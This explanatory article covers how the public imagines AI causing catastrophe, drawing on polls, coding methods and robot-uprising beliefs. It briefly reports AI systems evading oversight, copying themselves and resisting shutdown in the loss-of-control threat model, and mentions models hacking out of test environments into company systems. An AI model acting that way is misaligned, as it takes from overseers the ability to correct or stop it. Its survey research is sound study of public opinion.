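# How the public imagines AI could cause a catastrophe

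## What an imagined pathway to AI catastrophe is

An imagined pathway to AI catastrophe is the chain of events a person pictures between an AI system existing and a catastrophe happening. Most adults in the United States now tell pollsters that they see at least some risk of AI destroying humanity, but that figure doesn't show how they think it would happen.

Two people can both tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity while imagining different ways it would happen. One pictures armed robots that stop obeying orders and attack the people who built them. The other pictures software doing almost every job, so that wages and tax revenue collapse and, over ten or twenty years, so does the society that depended on them. The pollster records the same answer for both. Yet a treaty against autonomous weapons would do much to reassure the first person and nothing to reassure the second. Pointing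 out that a chatbot has no body would also reassure only the first, since software doesn't need a body to take someone's job.

Worry about AI's effect on work is common and growing. In August, the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that concern about AI was still rising among young Americans, who fear that it will take jobs. People can fear losing work without believing that job losses will bring down civilisation, and how many hold that belief is a separate question.

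### The four parts of a pathway

Anyone who spells out a pathway in full has to settle four things:

- who or what starts it
- by what means it does harm
- what the harm is
- how fast it comes

The catastrophe might start with a terrorist, a government, a company in a hurry, or an AI system acting on its own. It might also start with no one in particular, as when thousands of firms each replace a few workers. The means might be a weapon, an engineered virus, a cyberattack on the power grid, convincing lies spread widely, or the loss of wages. The harm ranges from a worse life to the death of everyone. The catastrophe could take minutes, as in a missile exchange, or a generation, as in a slow loss of human skills.

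These parts can vary independently. A terrorist with an AI assistant could release an engineered virus, and so could an AI system that no one controls. The means and the harm are the same in both cases, but who or what starts the catastrophe differs, which matters to anyone deciding whether to police the users of AI or restrain the systems themselves. Speed also matters, because people who expect a slow decline can also expect to notice it and change course.

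One widespread lay picture shows how the parts of a pathway work and how many of them a person can leave unspecified. It is the assumption that technology is competing with people and working its way towards a takeover of humankind. Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues describe it in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, a strategic brief for the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies public thinking. They count it among the "cultural mindsets" that Americans bring to the subject. The institute's later report, *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), explains that cultural mindsets are implicit ways of thinking that people take for granted.

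In the takeover picture, the technology itself starts the catastrophe. It has become a rival that wants to win, and no programmer, company or government appears in the story. The harm is a takeover, which could mean that people die, live on as servants, or only lose their say in how things go. "Working its way" suggests a slow approach, though the takeover itself could still happen overnight.

The means are simply missing. Nothing in the assumption explains how a computer program gets from competing with people to ruling them, so anyone who holds it has to borrow that step from somewhere. The FrameWorks Institute's brief names one likely lender, science fiction about robots taking over, alongside deeper beliefs about intelligence and humanity. It also reports that the public has no clear grasp of what AI is and isn't, which would make the gap harder to fill from knowledge. A robot army fits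 the gap neatly, though someone who has just lost a job to a piece of software might fill it with unemployment. (The takeover picture is the researchers' own summary of how many people think. One person's pathway would probably be patchier in some places and more vivid in others.)

### What people mean by "catastrophe"

Of the four parts, the harm is the one pollsters usually name, but their terms for it are imprecise. "Catastrophe" can mean human extinction. It can also mean collapse, in which many people survive but governments, trade and food supplies fail. Or it can mean a much worse life, in which people are alive and perhaps well fed, but are constantly watched, have no useful work, or have no influence over the systems that run their world.

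Specialists use the term "existential catastrophe" for human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. This definition includes a world of healthy, comfortable people who could never again decide anything important, but excludes a war that killed a billion people if the survivors rebuilt. Few people outside the field would classify the two cases this way. Usage also varies within the field, where "p(doom)" is shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' explainer on the term, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

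If a survey question doesn't specify the kind of catastrophe, respondents decide for themselves what it means, and so do people who read the results. In September 2026 the news outlet Politico published a poll on whether advanced AI could "destroy humanity". Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* presented it as a poll about human extinction, in which a majority saw at least a moderate risk that "our species is toast". That is a natural reading, but a respondent could have been thinking of bread queues and martial law instead.

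Researchers who survey AI experts have had the same problem. One question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) offered "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as a possible outcome of advanced AI. Some respondents might have had something less severe in mind, so the survey also asked separately about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI researchers need the outcome defined precisely, members of the public answering an online poll surely do too.

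The wording of a poll question may change the results a lot. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from late 2025, which Android Central reported, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "destroy humanity". When The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of that gap could come from people who think AI will destroy humanity without killing everyone. But the polls also differed in their samples, dates and answer options, so nobody can say how much of the gap this explains.

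### The main families of expert threat model

An expert threat model is a researcher's explicit account of how AI could cause severe harm, including the steps and conditions required. Most belong to one of four families. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological or chemical weapon that they could not have made without help. In loss of control, AI systems act against what people want, and people cannot correct or stop them. Axios describes a system that evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and attacks infrastructure, possibly after helping to build more powerful versions of itself faster than anyone could understand them. These two families receive most of the press coverage. In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people step by step in the economy, politics and culture, and people lose influence because the institutions around them no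 longer need them. This happens without a malicious actor or a sudden takeover. In accidents in critical systems, AI that helps to run something like a power grid or a missile-warning network fails badly, although nobody meant harm and the system was pursuing no aim of its own.

### American opinion in September 2026

In the week of 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, publicly resigned, writing that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time two people still at Anthropic backed up parts of the account, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's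 alignment science work (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), said that staff there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned.

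Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. After Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the top US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

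The London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting less than a week after Coxon's post. The margin of error was ±2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results for the upper half of the answer scale. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports the lower half, which agrees with the combined 22% that Landymore gives for "very small to no risk".

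| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant | 20% |
| Moderate | 26% |
| Small | 15% |
| None | 7% |
| No answer (the remainder) | about 15% |

The top three rows add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds". The largest group within that majority chose "moderate", the mildest of the three answers, and 37% of respondents called the risk significant or almost certain. The labels have no numbers attached, so someone who agreed exactly with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade could reasonably have chosen "moderate" or "significant".

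The poll gives almost no information about how people think AI would cause a catastrophe. The reported question covers only some of the four parts of a pathway. It names a harm, in words loose enough to cover several, and mentions "advanced AI" without specifying whether the AI acts alone or someone is using it. It gives no means or deadline. Someone who fears robots and someone who fears joblessness could both have answered "significant", and both could have been among the 48% who told Public First that AI is already good enough and that development should pause. So the 63% does not measure how many people expect a robot uprising, an engineered plague, or anything else in particular.

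Some experts have made this complaint about surveys of their own field. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey dwelt on human extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". His criticism seems fair when people use such a survey to decide which danger to guard against, but it matters less when they only want to learn how worried people are.

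The timing may have affected the answers too. The poll followed several days of headlines in which people who build AI said it might kill everyone. About half of respondents told Public First that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing. The coverage probably influenced some respondents, but measuring how much would require the same question from August. The closest available polls suggest a limited effect. Months before anyone had heard of Coxon, the Yahoo/YouGov poll had already found that a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, which is if anything a stronger answer than "moderate risk". People were also still worried at the end of the month, when Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though a question about concern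 mixes how likely people think an outcome is with how bad they think it would be.

The warnings could also have changed what people pictured, which a scale from "none" to "almost certain" would not measure. They were mostly about loss of control, so a respondent with no firm view might have pictured lost jobs one month and runaway AI the week the warnings appeared. But the most quotable lines gave an outcome and a probability, with very little about how the outcome would happen. Marks came closest to explaining how, by pointing to AI models that had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies. It would take several more steps for AI to kill everyone, and readers of a social media post had to imagine most of them.

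## How researchers find out what people imagine

Researchers have three main ways to find out what people imagine. Closed questions give people a list of causes to choose from. Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, and someone then has to sort the answers. In long interviews or focus groups, researchers can keep asking what would happen next. Closed questions appeal to pollsters because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but they reveal the least about how people expect a catastrophe to happen.

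### Closed lists of causes

The polling company YouGov regularly asks people to choose from a list up to three items that are "the most likely to cause human extinction". In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 US citizens that August, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% a meteor or asteroid, and 16% "robots / artificial intelligence". The list also included volcanoes, a religious apocalypse, solar flares and the bees dying out. Zombies got 3% and an alien invasion 2%, which roughly indicates how many people were joking or clicking at random.

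A list is useful for tracking change because the options can stay the same for years. YouGov (2023) reported that the share of Britons who picked robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, and then to 17% in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous and senior AI figures warned of extinction. But the figures don't show what the newly worried people were picturing.

The items also overlap. A person who expects AI to start a nuclear war could reasonably pick "nuclear war", "robots / artificial intelligence" or both. An unknown share of both the 55% who picked nuclear war and the 16% who picked AI may therefore have had this scenario in mind.

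The wording of a question can also affect what people imagine. The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated from its own poll that 48% of US adults expected AI to do more good than harm. Two months earlier, Monmouth University had put the figure at 9%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities suggested that this could make people imagine something hostile with a will of its own. The two polls also offered different answer options, so the description may explain only part of the gap.

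### Open-ended questions

*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports on a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks. The Observatory asks Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The question doesn't mention AI. Respondents count as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they mention only "technology".

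By this measure, awareness was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% later in 2026, after what the Observatory calls the "rogue AI summer". With a sample of only 300 people, chance alone could easily produce a rise from 12% to 15%, but would rarely produce one from 24% to 34%. The Observatory calls the method rough, says that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and trusts the trend more than any single percentage.

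The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* counts people as aware if they name AI or robots when asked for three causes of human extinction. This can overcount awareness, because a person can write "robots" without having any idea of what the robots would do. It can also undercount awareness, because someone who knows the argument well may still think that war, disease and climate change are likelier. Readers raised the second problem, and the Observatory accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference, because few people seriously worry about three other causes of extinction. That may be true, but people asked for three causes usually give three, so the survey would miss anyone who ranks AI fourth.

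The Observatory has also tried asking people for probabilities. Many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even when they seemed not to see any extinction risk from AI. Open-ended questions at least make it harder for people to make up an opinion on the spot.

People's answers to open-ended survey questions depend on what they have just seen. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study for the Observatory, Georgiadis asked 500 American and Dutch participants to list likely causes of human extinction, showed them a news article or video about the danger from AI, and asked again. On average, 40% of them added AI to their list or moved it up, though the share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. The study had no comparison group, and many participants must have guessed what the researcher hoped to find. Still, the results of a survey taken during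 a week of alarming headlines will partly reflect that coverage.

### Turning answers into percentages

To learn which pathways people imagine, a researcher could ask more directly, "How could AI cause human extinction?" The researcher would then have to sort hundreds of sentences by hand or with software before reporting any percentage. The answers and numbers in the rest of this example are invented.

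Researchers start with a pilot, in which a few dozen people answer, and read the responses to see which ideas recur. They then write a codebook, a list of categories, or codes, with rules for applying them. A useful entry has a name, a definition, an example and a note of what to leave out. The code "weapons" might cover missiles, armed drones and engineered viruses, but not the bare word "war". Without a pilot, researchers tend to write codes for the expert threat models they already know, and then have no code for answers such as "God will punish us for building it".

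Coders then read each answer and apply every code that fits. "It takes our jobs and we starve" gets both "unemployment" and "famine", so the percentages for all the codes can add up to more than 100.

Two people should code the same answers without seeing each other's work. If they often disagree, the rules are probably too vague. But simply counting how often they agree makes them look better than they are, because two people who applied codes at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

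kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here are two codes that two coders have applied to the same 200 answers:

| Invented numbers | "Weapons" | "Lost skills" |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply the code | 30 | 3 |
| Only the first coder applies it | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second coder applies it | 10 | 5 |
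| Neither applies it | 150 | 187 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance agreement | 0.68 | 0.923 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Each coder applies "weapons" to 40 of the 200 answers, or 20%. By chance, both would apply it to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the answers and both would leave it off 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%. They actually agree on 180 answers, or 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

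The coders agreed on 95% of answers for "lost skills", but kappa is only 0.35. Nearly all of that agreement is on answers that no coder marked as "lost skills". At least one coder applied the code to 13 answers, and they agreed on just three of those. Many imagined pathways are probably rare too, so reporting only raw agreement could hide unreliable codes.

Researchers often want a kappa of at least 0.6, and preferably 0.8, though these cut-offs are only conventions. When a code falls short, the coders discuss the answers they disagreed about, tighten the rule and code the answers again. A high kappa means that two people applied the rules in the same way, but both may have misunderstood the respondents in the same way.

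The last step is weighting, which makes some people's answers count for more so that the sample resembles the population. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents are graduates, but only 40% of the country's adults are. If 12 of the graduates and 2 of the 40 others mention robots, the raw figure is 14%. The researchers count each graduate as 0.67 of a person and everyone else as 1.5, which lowers the figure to 11%.

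Weighting can matter a lot for the online panels in these studies. One commenter on Georgiadis's summary of the study warned that 74% of the unweighted pool on Prolific, the recruitment website the Observatory uses, had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In the August 2025 poll, YouGov's weights ranged from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent counted almost a hundred times as much as another.

### Answers that lose their story

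Even careful coding can lose the pathway to catastrophe that a researcher wants to know about. If coders may apply only one code to "it takes our jobs and we starve", they have to choose between unemployment and famine, and either choice loses the link between the two.

Letting coders apply several codes to each answer solves only part of the problem. "Someone hacks it and launches missiles" and "AI hacks the missile system and launches them" would both get the codes "AI", "hacking" and "weapons", even though a person misuses AI in the first answer and AI acts with no one in control in the second.

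A better method is to code each part of the pathway separately: who or what starts it, the means, the harm and the speed.

| Invented answer | Who or what starts it | Means | Harm | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "it takes our jobs and we starve" | AI, or the employers who use it | Lost wages | Starvation | Not stated |
| "someone hacks it and launches missiles" | A human attacker | Missiles, through a hacked AI system | Not stated | Not stated |
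| "AI hacks the missile system and launches them" | AI | Missiles | Not stated | Not stated |
| "robots" | Robots | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The details that respondents leave out are also findings, provided the coders don't fill them in. A coder who has seen films about robot uprisings will be tempted to code "robots" as an armed uprising. If respondents mention missiles but not how fast the catastrophe happens, coders should leave the speed blank, because one of them may have been thinking of a war that lasted years.

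### The British study of 2024

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put an open-ended question to a much larger sample than the Observatory's. Their employer, Rethink Priorities, had considered including the question in its large regular survey, but open answers would have taken too much time and money, so they ran a separate two-minute survey on Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It asked people to name three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Of the 1,496 people who started, 1,452 remained after the researchers excluded residents of Northern Ireland and people who failed an attention check or wrote nonsense.

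Their codebook drew on a pilot of the same question, on earlier research and on the new answers themselves. It had 18 categories of cause, plus "other" and one for gibberish:

- **Conflict:** nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction; war and mass violence; terrorism; politics
- **Environment and space:** climate change; environment and pollution; natural disasters; cosmic events
- **Disease:** pandemics; man-made pandemics
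- **Population and supplies:** famine and drought; resource scarcity; overpopulation; underpopulation
- **Technology:** AI; technology in general
- **Other causes:** religious or supernatural events; aliens

(The six headings here are only for ease of reading. Elsey and Moss used a single list.)

The rules cover many borderline cases. "Diseases" counts as a pandemic, but "cancer" doesn't. Rising sea levels go under climate change and hurricanes under natural disasters. A nuclear accident doesn't count as a nuclear weapon. The AI category includes any reference to robots, AI or artificial intelligence and has no subdivisions, so a respondent who described an AI takeover from start to finish would be classified the same way as one who wrote only "AI".

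The codebook does record who starts a catastrophe in one case, because it separates pandemics that come from experiments or bioterrorism from all other pandemics. But if a respondent pictured a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus and wrote only "engineered virus", the answer would count as a man-made pandemic, with no record of AI's role.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini first assigned each distinct answer to one category and rated how well it fitted. In a second pass, it received the answer, the category and the definition, and rated whether the choice was right. Elsey and Moss thought the model's categories were very good but had not formally tested them, so a human coder went through all the answers, sorted by category and by fit, and confirmed or changed the result. With only one human coder, they could not calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between coders. The coder also saw the model's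 choice before deciding, which may have made it easier to agree. This hardly matters for answers as short as "climate change", but it would be a real weakness for whole explanations.

An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 10% for natural disasters and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids. These estimates are weighted by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote.

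### Why a list usually gives a higher figure

Elsey and Moss compared their results with YouGov's British list from the year before:

| Cause of extinction | Picked from a list, 2023 | Named without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

The order is similar, but AI scores almost twice as high when it is on a list. The real gap is probably larger. Nearly everyone in the open-ended survey named three causes, whereas the percentages in YouGov's poll suggest that people there picked about two. AI therefore made up about 3% of the causes people wrote down and more than 8% of the ones they picked. (The nuclear figures are harder to compare. Elsey and Moss put plain "war" in a category of its own, and 75% of people named either that or weapons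 of mass destruction.)

Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible when they see it listed. Or they may think of it but feel too silly to write it down until a pollster's list makes it seem respectable. The first seems more likely to be the main cause, because most people did not closely connect AI with extinction. YouGov found in 2023 that when AI came up, only 17% of Britons thought first of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

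There is also a little evidence that embarrassment stops some people from admitting their fears about AI. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans what percentage of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, but only 9% said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own opinion and attributed it to others, though Rethink Priorities acknowledges that they may just have guessed badly.

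The number of answers people can give also matters. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities also asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, and only 4% picked AI. That same month, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine possible causes one at a time, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. People who picked AI in the first survey could not also pick nuclear war, while YouGov's respondents could be concerned about every cause, and one in ten were concerned about all nine. The Observatory's open-ended question, which Americans also answered that month, produced a figure of 12%.

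YouGov had also asked, before mentioning any cause, how concerned people were about the end of the human race. Only 43% were concerned, a smaller share than for the end of the human race caused by nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%) or AI (46%). Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because the end of the human race includes its end by any of these causes. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a specific story more likely than the broader event that includes it.

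The three-point gap for AI is within the poll's margin of error, but the 23-point gap for nuclear weapons isn't. People may also treat "concern" as something other than a probability, and find it hard to be concerned about an ending with no stated cause. Either way, naming the cause seems to give people something to picture, so a poll that names it can measure how they react to the picture but not whether they had it beforehand.

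Listing AI as an option doesn't always produce a higher number. In December 2025 the Observatory found 24% without a list, well above the 16% that YouGov had found in the United States four months earlier with AI on its list. The reversal could be because YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, because its sample was larger and weighted, or because opinion was moving quickly. AI may also have become a cause Americans think of without help, in which case the gap between open and closed questions should keep shrinking.

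### Interviews and focus groups

Unlike a fixed list of options, an interview lets researchers ask people what they think would happen next. Someone who says that AI will take over can explain whether it would need an army, who would let it happen and why nobody would switch it off. Long conversations also bring out assumptions that people would never write in a survey's text box because they seem too obvious to mention, like the cultural mindsets that the FrameWorks Institute describes. In a focus group, researchers can hear which stories other people find convincing, though the whole group may adopt one confident speaker's account of how a catastrophe would happen.

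Interview studies usually have few participants. Twenty interviews can show that some people imagine a particular pathway to catastrophe and how they connect its steps, but not whether 5% or 50% of the country believes it. Persistent questioning can also prompt ideas that people didn't have before the interview. Someone who has never thought about how AI could kill anyone will often work out an answer to be polite, and the transcript won't show that they had only just thought of it.

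YouGov has tried to interview large numbers of people by using an AI interviewer. Between 15 and 30 April 2026, its software held 1,263 text conversations with British adults. It began each one by asking the participant to imagine meeting the leaders of the biggest AI companies, and then asked, "What would you want to say to them about AI?" It followed up with up to 12 questions based on the answers. Participants had chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, which people who dislike AI may be less willing to do, and YouGov says the participants don't represent the country.

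AI also helped sort the conversations into 14 topics and wrote a description of each, and YouGov added a human analysis. Analysts could trace every quotation back to its transcript, which guards against invented quotations. But the published results include no measure of agreement, so they don't show whether a second person would have sorted the conversations the same way.

One topic, "safety and catastrophic risk", came up in 26% of the interviews. It combines loss of human control, weapons, military use and long-term threats to humanity's existence, so one percentage covers several different pathways. Fears of catastrophe also appear under other headings. YouGov printed one man's prediction of "greed, war, market corruption and collapse in society" under ethics and fairness. Another man, who expected job losses on a scale that could bring "mass civil unrest", is quoted under employment.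 A third, worried about criminals imitating a child's voice, also feared a loss of control, and his words appear under misuse. The same conversation can count towards several topics, so these men may also be among the 26%. But the topic percentages don't show how many people connected unemployment to unrest, or greed to collapse, though the transcripts probably do.

### Sorting 12,000 metaphors

Software can also help with very large numbers of short answers. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. It asked them, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the phrase "AI is like".

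A language model converted each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers. A second program found 50 clusters, a number nobody had set in advance. About a fifth of the answers fitted none of them. The researchers then discussed the 50 clusters and merged them into 20, for example putting "a chef combining ingredients" with "stringing together ideas". Finally, the software placed each leftover answer in the nearest group if its similarity met a threshold the team had chosen after looking at examples. About 90% of the answers ended up in a group.

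The team checked its categories by discussing them until everyone agreed. This is a normal way to develop categories, but it doesn't test them as two independent coders would, because it doesn't measure how much the members disagreed at first.

The most common groups were tools and brains (10% each) and search engines (9%). Assistants and robots came next, at 8% each, and the share for robots grew during the study. The robot figure doesn't measure how many Americans fear a robot uprising, because the group includes a reference to the Terminator but also "a robot that tries to think", which doesn't sound fearful. The question was about how AI works, so people had no reason to mention danger. The group for thieves (0.5%) is also mixed, combining complaints about plagiarism with fears for people's jobs.

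Cheng and colleagues also had to guard against a newer problem, participants using chatbots to write their answers. They blocked pasting, compared each answer with ChatGPT's output, and removed 276 that looked too similar. Anyone who now asks the public how AI could cause a catastrophe will need similar checks, or the results may reflect what chatbots write rather than what people imagine.

### How much research codes the pathway itself

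Very little of this work counts the ways ordinary people imagine AI causing a catastrophe. YouGov's lists and the Observatory's question place AI among other threats. Elsey and Moss did the same with a better sample and a detailed codebook. The metaphor study sorted the things people think AI resembles, and the AI-led interviews were sorted by topic. Some researchers have coded explanations, including people's reasons for rejecting the claim that AI could cause extinction and the worries of AI researchers, but neither is a count of the pathways ordinary people imagine.

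Part of the difficulty is that few people name AI as a cause of extinction. In Elsey and Moss's sample of 1,452, 9% did, or about 130 people. If the researchers had asked each of them how it would happen, a pathway that one in ten described would have rested on about 13 answers, too few for a reliable percentage and far too few to compare men with women or the young with the old. Asking all 1,452 would have produced plenty of answers, but most would have come from people who hadn't thought of AI as a cause of extinction until the researchers mentioned it.

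## Robot uprisings and the belief that AI needs a body

In the usual story of a robot uprising, machines become more capable than people, stop taking orders, and defeat people by physical force. It is clear who starts the catastrophe and how, but less clear whether people end up dead or enslaved. The story often doesn't explain why the machines rebel.

Specialists think this story strongly influences the public. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar says it is common and problematic to picture a humanoid machine that is either a servant or a "warrior killer robot". The experts mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These mentions show what experts believe the public has absorbed, and the experts could be wrong.

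In both the *Terminator* series and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer without a robot body starts the catastrophe. Skynet, a military computer network, starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off, and robots hunt the survivors afterwards. HAL, which has a voice, a red lens and control of a spaceship, kills most of the crew with the ship's equipment.

The uprising picture can involve three different beliefs:

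- AI is a robot.
- A robot is the frightening kind of AI.
- AI without a body can't do physical harm.

People can hold any of these without the others. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day knows that AI isn't always a robot, but may still think it couldn't hurt anyone without a body. Someone else may like robots but worry about software getting into a power station. Only the belief that AI needs a body to do physical harm (the "body assumption") gives people a reason to dismiss a warning about software. Most of the research is about the other two.

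### Do people think AI is a robot?

Before chatbots became popular, many people associated AI with robots. In 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* reported on an online survey of 1,078 people from a British market research panel, weighted to match the UK population. The survey asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 wrote an answer. About 42% of the answers described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and a quarter of all the answers (156) mentioned robots.

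The summary of *Scary Robots* overstates this finding when it says that 25% "thought it meant robots", as do Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) when they write of a quarter of the British population in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*. The 156 people who mentioned robots were only about 14% of the full sample, and mentioning robots isn't the same as thinking that AI means robots. Someone who wrote that AI helps robots make decisions would have mentioned them while understanding the difference.

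Cave and colleagues also measured reactions to an idea they labelled "Uprising". In their account, it is the dark side of a hope for military dominance: people build intelligent machines to gain power over their enemies, and that power turns on them. This would explain how the machines in the story come to have weapons. The statement that respondents saw was much milder: "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us." Some 44% had come across the idea, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. As for whether it would come true, 30% thought it likely and 16% unlikely. (People answered the last two questions on ten-point scales, and the researchers counted only the three points at each end.)

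These figures don't measure belief in a robot uprising. The statement mentions computers but no robots, and respondents had just read a definition of AI that was about software. A person could also expect computers to become more powerful than people, and be concerned about it, without expecting them to turn on anyone or use force. More respondents (51%) were concerned about a different outcome, in which AI makes people too reliant on machines and replaces humans in jobs, relationships and socialising.

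The link with robots looked stronger in the United States. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 people in spring 2020, using quotas for age, education and gender. Asked to describe AI in one word, 36.7% chose "robot" or something similar. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* cites an earlier survey in which Poles most often gave a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car as examples of AI.

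Many of the Americans, though, seem to have thought of robots first without defining AI as robots. When Nader and colleagues asked whether they tended to think of AI as having a body, 51.2% said that it depended on the context, 18.9% thought of it as disembodied, 16.3% thought of it as embodied, and the rest weren't sure.

The team first held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched film clips, including some from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant called such doomsday scenarios realistic, and the example they gave was an AI that is brilliant in one way but stupid in another, and burns the world by accident while trying to optimise a product. The others worried more about bias, privacy and surveillance. In the later survey, 228 people (19%) chose "take over the world" from a list of things AI could do, while 624 (51%) chose "replace human jobs".

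Nader and colleagues expected people who learn about AI from entertainment to be more likely to believe in a takeover, but found no such relationship. They did report that people who think films and games show AI realistically were more likely to believe in one, but the gap is small. By their published counts, 24% of people who found the portrayals realistic thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who didn't. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. The paper gives a much lower probability, perhaps because its test also included people with no firm view. Even if the relationship is real, expecting a takeover may make people find *The Terminator* more believable, rather than the reverse.

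### After ChatGPT

Chatbots have replaced robots as the first thing Americans think of when they think of AI. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and asked what kind of AI came to mind first. Chatbots came top with 29%. Robots and science fiction together got 8%, barely ahead of images and videos at 7%. The 8% includes people who named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so the share who thought of an actual robot must be lower.

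Older surveys suggest the change was gradual. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, YouGov gave Americans a list of ten technologies and asked which they thought of first. "Robotic automation systems" still led with 20%, ahead of tools that generate text (13%) and customer support chatbots (10%).

German evidence suggests that people now associate AI with ChatGPT as well as with robots. For *Free word association analysis of students' perception of artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt asked school students for three things they associated with AI. Before ChatGPT's release, 55% named robots. Afterwards, 41% named robots and 39% named ChatGPT. The most common pair of answers after the release was "robot" and "Chat GPT", which 17% of students gave. The students surveyed after the release were almost two years younger on average, so age may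 explain part of the change.

| When | Who answered | Task | Share naming robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2019 | 622 people in the UK | Describe AI to a friend | 25% |
| Spring 2020 | 1,222 people in the US | Describe AI in one word | 37% |
| September 2021 to January 2022 | 526 German students | Give three associations | 55% |
| May to June 2023 | 310 German students | Give three associations | 41% |
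| August 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Choose from ten technologies | 20% |
| May 2023 to August 2024 | Almost 12,000 people in the US | Complete "AI is like" | 8% |
| February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Name the first type of AI that comes to mind | 8%, including science fiction |

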